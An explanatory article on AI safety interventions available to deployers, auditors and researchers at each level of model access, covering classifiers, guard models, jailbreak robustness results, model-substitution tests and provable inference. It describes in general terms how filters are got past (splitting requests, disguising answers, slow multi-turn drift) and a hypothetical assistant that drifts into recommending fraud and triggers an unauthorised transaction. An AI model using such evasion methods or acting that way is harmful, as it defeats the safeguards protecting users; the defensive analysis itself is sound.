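# Safety interventions open to outside parties at each level of access to an AI model

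## Who the outside parties are and what each level of access exposes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A model's developer is the company that trains it and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Everyone else is an outside party. Outside parties can still work on safety by filtering what goes into a model and what comes out, testing it for dangerous abilities, steering it while it runs, or training it further. How much of this they can do depends on their access, meaning which parts of the model the developer lets them see or change.

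A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or service on a model it did not train. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial advisory firm whose assistant runs on another company's model. The assistant's advice shifts little by little until, after some weeks, it is recommending a fraudulent product to the firm's clients. In the end it also sets off a transaction that nobody authorised. When the firm looks for the cause, its own logs, prompts and records of tool use can show whether someone tampered with its documents or slipped instructions into a prompt, but not whether the fault lies in the model's training.

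An auditor, which many publications call an "evaluator", is an outside body that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims. An auditor may need to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack if its safeguards fail, but refusals interfere with that test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to have versions of a model without its guardrails, since only these can put an upper bound on the risk.

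Researchers usually want to learn something more general. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed twelve of them for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, and one wanted to know how training on human ratings changes behaviour that the training never targeted. Without the training data, this researcher could not tell whether a worrying behaviour came directly from the data or from how the model generalised from it.

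Outside researchers often have only text to work with, while a developer's own teams may see everything. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and ordinary users often observe behaviour in real use that does not appear in controlled tests.

### How a model produces a token

Following a single step of a language model's work is the easiest way to see what each level of access exposes. The model writes one token at a time. Software splits text into these tokens, which are often shorter than a word. In Bucknall and Trager's example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language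 Models* (2024) describes. One part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and another processes each token's list separately. The numbers that pass between the layers are called activations.

After the last layer the model has a list of activations x for the current position. It multiplies x by a matrix U that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per candidate token, the logit, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives for a token w as

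logit(w) = x · U(w)

A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / sum of exp(logit(v)) over all tokens v

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are the same as the gaps between the logits, so only the logits' absolute level is lost.

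The software then chooses the next token, a step called sampling. It can take the most probable token every time or draw at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again. The probability of an entire reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step, so someone who can obtain the log-probabilities of a given text can work out how likely a reply is without waiting for the model to produce it.

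Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts describes a setting that lets users intervene just before the draw by adding a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit. Adding −100 to the logit of the leading token in the example above practically eliminates that token and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Models that "reason" before they answer run the same loop for longer. The tokens they generate before the answer form the reasoning trace, which the developer may show, summarise or hide.

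The weights are the numbers in U, in the table of embeddings and in every layer. Activations differ with each text, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model or edits it. Training relies on gradients. A gradient records how a small change to an input, an activation or a weight would change a chosen score. If the score measures error, the trainer computes its gradient for every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

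new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model, with new examples or rewards. A tester can also compute gradients without changing the weights, for instance to find which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful reply.

### Six levels of access

With text access, a person can send a prompt and read the sampled tokens but can't see what happens in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that this access does not allow anyone to study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless treats text access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields evidence about the particular system and the auditor can repeat queries easily. Deployers can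 also add their own filters, because they control everything between the user and the model.

Some outsiders get more text, or text from a model with fewer safeguards. A developer can show them the reasoning trace, switch off the classifiers that block prompts and replies, or offer snapshots from earlier in training. It can also offer a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

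Log-probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to tokens before one was sampled. Some services return only the chosen token's log-probability, while others include those of several likely alternatives. Some also let customers adjust the logits.

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model's weights indirectly, without seeing them. The customer supplies examples or a rule for giving rewards. The developer then computes the gradients, updates a copy of the model and gives the customer text access to the result.

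Outsiders with access to activations and gradients on someone else's machines specify a computation, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this access "de facto white-box" when outsiders can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run, inspect and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some companies publish weights for anyone to download, as with the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

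| Level | What a person can observe | What a person can change | Interventions it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Replies and their timing | Prompts; the product around the model | Input and output filters; standing instructions; usage limits; test sets; adversarial prompting |
| Text with reasoning traces or reduced safeguards | Reasoning traces; replies without refusals or filters; earlier snapshots | Which version runs and which safeguards are on | Monitoring of reasoning traces; worst-case capability tests; separate tests of safeguards |
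| Log-probabilities | Scores of candidate tokens | Sampling settings; on some services, logits | Probability-based measurement; steering through logits; probability-guided attacks |
| Fine-tuning service | Replies of the retrained model | Weights, indirectly, through examples or rewards | Safety fine-tuning; elicitation of hidden abilities; tests of whether safeguards survive retraining |
| Activations and gradients on the developer's machines | Activations, attention patterns, gradients | Activations while the model runs | Probes; steering through activations; ablation; gradient-based and latent-space attacks |
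| Weights | Every number in the model | Every number in the model, for good | Weight editing; comparison of weights between versions; unrestricted retraining; independent hosting |

Access to a model's weights includes its log-probabilities, activations and gradients, but lesser levels of access in the table do not always include those listed before them, because developers and hosting companies sell them separately. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* lists OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini as open to fine-tuning with rewards, and GPT-5 as open by invitation. Microsoft's documentation on reasoning models listed log-probabilities and logit adjustment as unsupported for those models. So a customer could retrain o4-mini but could not get the probabilities of its tokens. Access can also vary within a product line. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*,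 one user reported getting an error when requesting log-probabilities from most of the GPT-5 series, but obtained some from GPT-5.1.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, which is a reason to withhold these seemingly harmless numbers. The formula for the logits suggests how outsiders could do this. Because the list x is far shorter than the vocabulary, the model's logits vary in far fewer independent ways than there are tokens. Someone who collects enough logits can count those ways to find the length of x.

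Developers can also withdraw a level of access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the company's self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

A developer can also let researchers change a model's internals without letting them see those internals. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can set part of a model to zero and learn from the effect (an ablation) without knowing what values were there before. Similarly, someone could train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property from the activations, while the activations stay on the developer's machines. A developer worried about copying therefore has options besides fully opening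 or closing access to the model's internals.

### Information and time

A person can hold a model's weights but lack other information about it, such as what text it was trained on, what safeguards surround the deployed product, or what the developer's own tests found. Charnock and colleagues sort such information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and they grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For training data, the minimal grade includes a list of excluded topics and sources. The comprehensive grade adds the make-up of the datasets and a controlled way to query them.

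A study can fail for lack of information about a model even when the researchers have all the access they need. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who assumed that a model had been trained on human ratings and explained its behaviour on that basis. After publication, several credible sources told the author that it had not been, which invalidated the explanation.

Evaluators need time because tests take a while to design, debug and repeat. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes a minimum of 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, log-probabilities reduce the random variation in test results, so an evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision. But access and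 time can't always replace each other. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, remains very hard to find through text alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The term "structured access" comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). It means a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to stop the user from using the system harmfully or bypassing the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding it. Shevlane distinguishes use controls, such as vetting customers or forbidding spam, from modification and reproduction controls, such as keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

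The case for such an arrangement rests on the difficulty of releasing only part of a model. When researchers at Microsoft published the chatbot DialoGPT, they left out the final piece of code, which produces text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users who found substitute code online had the complete model, and the rest could do nothing with it. An interface gives the developer finer control. Shevlane expected interfaces to eventually go beyond text and allow fine-tuning that the developer approves, as well as interpretability tools that a researcher uploads and the developer runs. His answer to the objection that this concentrates power in developers is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum of access for outside researchers.

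Bucknall and Trager asked what an interface would have to offer researchers. They classified access by what a person does to a model: sampling from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals or modifying them. A fifth category, "meta", covers training data, snapshots, families of related models and documentation. Of the 66 safety papers they reviewed, nearly all sampled from a model, and almost three quarters of those on alignment (making models behave as their users intend) also fine-tuned one. Company researchers studied models to which they had internal access in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of their 18. The search started from the publications of five AI organisations and then followed citations, so it probably overstates the companies' share of the field. This bias less easily explains the gap in access between company researchers and academics.

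Casper and colleagues borrowed their terms from software testing. Black-box access lets outside parties query a system and see its outputs, grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system. They added de facto white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers contextual information such as code, data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

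Charnock and colleagues combined these colours with information and time to define three Access Levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information, but it still offers more than a paying customer gets because it includes reasoning traces, helpful-only models and the ability to turn off safety classifiers. AL2 adds log-probabilities, a choice of sampling methods and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning toward an objective that the evaluator defines. In January 2026, they judged that developers could feasibly provide AL2, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

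The shared colours hide some real disagreement about what belongs where.

| Form of access | Bucknall and Trager | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | No separate entry | No separate entry | Black-box | Grey-box in the glossary; "model internals" in the list of access types |
| Logits and log-probabilities | Sampling | Grey-box | Grey-box to view, white-box to change | Grey-box in the glossary; "sampling interfaces" in the list |
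| Fine-tuning on one's own data | Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box | A separate entry |
| Viewing activations | Inspecting | Grey-box by definition, though the techniques that rely on them require more | Grey-box | "Model internals" |
| Training data | Meta | Outside-the-box | Information, not model access | White-box in the glossary; "system information" in the list |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in yet another sense, for the position of a deployer who has logs, prompts and tool records but cannot see the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues' grey-box investigator, by contrast, may read activations and retrain the model. An auditor who uploads fine-tuning data to a developer's service is doing grey-box work under the 2026 scheme but white-box work under the 2024 one. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label alone which tests an auditor was able to run. Casper and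 colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

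## Adding filters and limits around a model reached only through text

A deployer with text access can add instructions before the user's message, screen the message before passing it on, screen the reply before showing it, and decide which actions a reply may trigger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical advisory firm, whose assistant drifted toward a fraudulent product, had all these options.

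### What a deployer can add

The easiest addition is a system prompt, which is text that the deployer places before every conversation. The firm's might tell the assistant to recommend only products from an approved list and to pass tax questions to a human adviser. Developers also use system prompts, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists changes to them among its remedies for harmful outputs. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. But it is only more text for the model to continue, so it makes unwanted replies less likely without ruling them out. Conflicting instructions from a user or a retrieved document may override it, and the deployer gets no signal when it fails.

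An input classifier is a separate model that checks a message before the main model receives it. It can stop openly harmful requests and save the deployer the cost of a reply, but it can't check the reply itself because it runs before there is one. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report on an output classifier that their company built and released. They describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs. They also mention conversations that escalate slowly and instructions hidden in web pages that the model retrieves.

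An output classifier checks the reply itself, so it can catch harm that first appears there. It will still miss a reply that looks like ordinary advice and is harmful only because of facts outside the conversation, such as the fraud behind the firm's product. It also may not cover actions. Lenin and colleagues, for example, leave tool calls out of scope unless they appear as text in the reply.

A model that can take actions needs limits on its tools and permissions, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. The advisory firm could cap the size of transfers, require the client to confirm each one, or give its assistant a login that can read accounts but not move money. These limits hold even when an attacker fully controls the conversation. In the hypothetical case, they would have prevented the unauthorised transaction but not the weeks of bad advice before it, because recommending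 products was the assistant's job.

People can approve an action before it happens or review conversations afterwards. Approval suits rare actions with serious consequences. It is too slow for ordinary replies, so reviewers usually see those after the user has read them, and can then only close an account, correct the advice or fix a rule. Reviewers also need a way to choose which conversations to read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation. Claude returns the kind of harm, if any, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison was with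 another classifier, the figures leave out any harm that both missed. A deployer could send a similar instruction after each reply. Anthropic's version adds little computation partly because it reuses computation stored from the conversation, which a deployer can do only if the developer's service supports it.

Logs let a deployer reconstruct an incident and find misuse spread over many individually harmless requests, but they do not prevent anything by themselves. Keeping them can conflict with confidentiality, and some business customers do not allow the developer to retain their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a product for these customers that looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

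### Building an output classifier and setting its threshold

The builder of an output classifier starts with a written policy. The policy for HaloGuard 2.0 has 46 parts, 17 of which describe harmless content, and is divided into 2,940 subcategories. The builder then collects example replies on both sides of each boundary between harmful and harmless content. For arson, a working method for setting a fire is harmful, while an account of how investigators examine one is not. Lenin and colleagues generated 478,532 such replies, using ordinary models for refusals and cautious answers and models with reduced safety training for harmful ones. Each label depends only on the reply, so a refusal counts as safe however harmful the request was.

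Training on such examples can go wrong in a way that ordinary test scores hide. Nearly 98% of the harmful replies in this collection were harmful from their first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. Lenin and colleagues checked for this by pairing the same prompt with one safe and one harmful reply, and the classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 new replies, including many that turned harmful partway through. This removed 38% of the false positives and raised its average F1 score on six English benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

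F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A deployer can run the same paired test on any classifier before adopting it.

The classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the deployer chooses the threshold at which to act. If the judge is an ordinary language model, the score can come from its log-probabilities. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless replies, so a deployer can start by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it withstood attacks. A deployer could match that rate by scoring 100,000 harmless replies from its own product and setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest score.

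The deployer must also decide when the classifier runs. If it runs only on the complete reply, the user must either wait for the verdict or read the text before it has been checked. A streaming classifier scores the reply token by token and can cut it off, but it has to judge the opening before it is clear whether the reply will be harmful. An opening such as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may lead to a refusal, a textbook summary or a recipe. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore acts when a single token scores at least 0.975, which catches short harmful replies, or when two in a row score at least 0.70, which catches gradual drift. Streaming seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average loss of about two points for its streaming classifier compared with the whole-reply version. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a classifier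 to forecast whether the rest of a reply will be harmful.

### Ready-made guard models

Several organisations publish guard models, which are ready-made classifiers for prompts and replies, so few deployers need to train a classifier from scratch. The weights are often public, so a deployer that has only text access to its main model can still run the guard on its own machines. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard sort text into categories fixed in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy that the deployer writes and returns a verdict with its reasoning. For tests on a financial agent, *FinVault* (2026) gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy with six categories, including unauthorised financial operations, exposure of sensitive data and fraud. A deployer would have to retrain a fixed-category guard to add a category such as unauthorised financial operations.

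Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese conversations. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Guard model | Prompts | Final replies | Replies in English | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
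| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 88.7 |

The number in brackets is the model's size in billions of weights, which predicts little about its score here. The gap between Llama Guard 4 and the others is large enough to matter in practice. Differences of two or three points are less informative, because three language models assigned most of the correct answers by majority vote. Harmful replies made up 45% of the test set, a far larger share than in most products.

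Scores like these do not show how well a guard follows a deployer's own policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy and asked them to name every rule the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model (120B) named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. With about 29 rules, some of them exceptions to others, it scored 2.0%, compared with 35.3% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5. The guard's score rose to 42.3% when it was asked about one rule at a time and shown the relevant parts of the policy. Naming every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures are not a filter's error rates. They suggest that a deployer should avoid nested exceptions or split a long policy into separate questions, though splitting requires more calls to the guard. Typical mistakes included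 reacting to a keyword in a statement the chatbot had only quoted or denied, and applying an exception because of one phrase.

Results from newer guards don't show which kind is better. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents an 8B model for user-defined policies that was more accurate than GPT-5.2 on one benchmark but caught fewer of the violations there (82.2% versus 93.8%). On a second benchmark, GPT-5.2 had the higher F1.

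The guards differ more clearly in speed. On one data-centre processor, *BabelSafe* (2026) measured 9 to 17 seconds per item for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and usually about 0.2 seconds for Llama Guard 4. Absolute times depend heavily on the set-up; *RealGuard* (2026), for example, measured 0.06 seconds for Llama Guard 4. But a guard that writes out its reasoning will always take longer than one that writes only a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where an explained verdict matters more than speed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks. A deployer could therefore run a fast guard on everything and use the slow one only on what the fast one flags.

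### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A second stage is useful even when the first is accurate, because harmful replies are rare. Suppose a product sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of roughly 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 170 hours a day. If the deployer instead blocked every flagged reply, it would turn away about 50 harmless users for each harmful reply it stopped.

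Now suppose that a second classifier examines only the flagged replies, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 95 ≈ 90

false alarms = 0.02 × 5,000 = 100

Reviewing the remaining alarms takes a little over six hours, and almost half of them are real. The second classifier runs on about 0.5% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive. Adding it raises the number of missed replies by five, to ten in total. A single classifier would have to wrongly flag only one harmless reply in 10,000 to produce as few false alarms.

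The 2% in this calculation is optimistic, because a harmless reply that misled the first classifier may well mislead the second, particularly if both learned from similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to attempted attacks. Two text-based classifiers agreed with each other more closely than one of them did with a probe, which works from the model's activations. A deployer should therefore test the second classifier on replies that the first one flagged rather than on a general benchmark.

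A filter that blocks 95% of attempts protects less well against people who deliberately try to get past it than against accidents. Someone who tries ten different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to limit how often an account can retry after a block.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

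Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters under sustained attack. Its Constitutional Classifiers defend against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which has an input classifier and a streaming output classifier. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

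Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless questions. In a public competition with rewards for breaking it, participants found one universal jailbreak.

Later testers got past the filters by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. These methods often make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one method and 32% under another. The variation is worrying, though, because a better disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

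Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates a reply together with the conversation that led to it. This needed 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which takes very little compute to run. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the probe's score with a text classifier's.

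| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row is a reconstruction with newly set thresholds, which may explain why its refusal rate is lower than the original's 0.38 points. A jailbreak counts as "serious" here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

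The gain from judging the whole exchange looks real, since the rate of serious jailbreaks fell by half in two separately tested systems. The evidence that the probe improves robustness further is thin, because testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, when the rate for the two text classifiers would yield between one and two. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the two text classifiers, with much effort and automated tools. The probe's effect on cost is much clearer, and the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

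A deployer can copy everything in the third row. It can write a constitution, generate examples, judge each reply alongside its prompt, set thresholds on harmless traffic and put a small classifier in front of a large one. It cannot copy the probe, because text access does not expose activations, so on these figures it would pay about eight times as much for computing as Anthropic does. Anthropic's final system also went through more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, and a deployer that copies the design without comparable testing has no reason to expect the same robustness.

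### How filters fail, and the signs

A classifier has no basis for flagging harm that its policy leaves out, and reviewers who see only flagged replies won't discover the gap. Complaints about replies with low harm scores can reveal it, but reviewing a random sample of unflagged replies is more reliable. Published error rates are little help, because the benchmark may follow a different policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found an English benchmark that labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, so a guard that allows the request is marked wrong.

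A guard's performance in other languages is hard to predict from its English results. Most of the guards in the table above did better on Chinese replies than on English ones, but Llama Guard 4 did worse. In *Exstill* (2026), one guard scored 75.8 on English prompts and 56.3 on prompts in five other languages. A deployer can look for such differences by translating a fixed set of examples and comparing the results, or by watching for languages in which the guard flags unusually little.

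Harm spread over many turns can escape a classifier that judges each exchange separately. Giving the classifier more of the conversation helps only up to its input limit. *RePolicy* (2026), for example, ran Llama Guard 4 on AI agent transcripts with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which a long session can easily exceed. The typical sign of harm spread this way is an account with many scores just below the threshold and none above it. Adding up scores by account, or judging whole conversations from the logs, can reveal it.

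Over-blocking is easier to notice, since users rephrase harmless questions or give up. *Exstill* found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Lenin and colleagues saw false alarms caused by single words, such as "coke" meaning the drink and "kill" in "kill the lights". A streaming classifier that stops replies at the first token is probably reacting to the prompt.

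A developer's filters can block requests that a deployer's filters allow. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. A deployer building a tool for toxicologists could therefore allow such questions in its own filter and still not get Fable 5's answers.

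The developer can also change its filters while a product is in use. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports on a new classifier that blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A deployer that has changed nothing itself may notice such a change only as a jump in refusals or a drop in answer quality. Sending the same harmless and borderline prompts every day, with the deployer's own filters switched off, helps it tell the developer's changes from its own mistakes.

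## Testing a model through text and reasoning traces

A developer can also invalidate an auditor's findings by changing its filters without notice, because the system that was audited may differ from the one people now use. Auditors and researchers with text access therefore have to establish what they are testing before they start.

### Establishing which model answered

Many services offer a model under two names, one for a specific dated version and one that always refers to the newest version. Auditors should ask for the dated version, a practice called version pinning, and record the system prompt, sampling settings and tools. Charnock and colleagues also want auditors to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so that they can repeat their tests and developers can't pick out the best runs.

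Pinning a model version does not necessarily keep the filters or routing around it the same. Someone who tested Claude Fable 5 on biology through the public service soon after its launch would mostly have measured Opus 5, because Anthropic's safeguards passed almost all such questions to that model. In tests of AI agents, results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.

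A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model may also save money by quietly serving a compressed or cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, look for such substitutions by comparing samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets:

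MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of replies differ. Suppose every reply is "yes" or "no", and two replies have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "yes" half the time and the service answers "yes" 90% of the time. The average similarity is then 0.5 between two of the trusted copy's replies, 0.82 between two of the service's replies, and 0.5 between a reply from each. MMD² is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, which is 0.32. Two identical models would score about 0. To judge whether a score could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets score at least as high.

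With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

The test can show that a service's replies differ from those of a trusted copy of the model, but not why. The cause could be harmless, such as a different default setting. Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of a closed model, but they can still detect a change by comparing the service's replies with its earlier ones. A host can evade both tests if it recognises the test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

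Secure hardware offers evidence that does not depend on the model's replies. A chip in the server computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts, and someone else compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes a design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a separate server releases decryption keys only if the fingerprints match. But NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee for its H100 processors. This is a serious gap for an audit, since the company under audit may control the building where the servers are.

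A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment, a file that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider computes a proof that those weights produced the reply, and the client checks the proof against the commitment. If an auditor tests a model under a published commitment, users can later check that the replies they receive come from the same weights.

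*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. The commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing replies with proofs took roughly 72 times as much processor time as producing them without proofs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

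Proofs take too many resources to produce for every reply in an ordinary product. The team does not promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match. A proof also covers only the model's computation, so it can't show that a filter blocked a request before the model received it.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose that a model fails at a rate p and that trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

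(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model doesn't fail in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that limit, a product with a million uses a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

By the same arithmetic, spot checks with FlashProve take less computation than proving every reply. If a client demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies and all are valid, the provider has probably substituted another model for fewer than 1% of replies. At the reported speed, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take one processor about 47 minutes. The check works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies the client will choose.

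Independence is easy to lose, because testers often draw many replies to each prompt. If the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the extra replies add little information. With m replies per prompt and a correlation r between their outcomes, a standard approximation is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table gives the resulting upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 replies without a failure.

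| Prompts × replies per prompt | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 300 × 10 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 1.0% |
| 30 × 100 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.5% |

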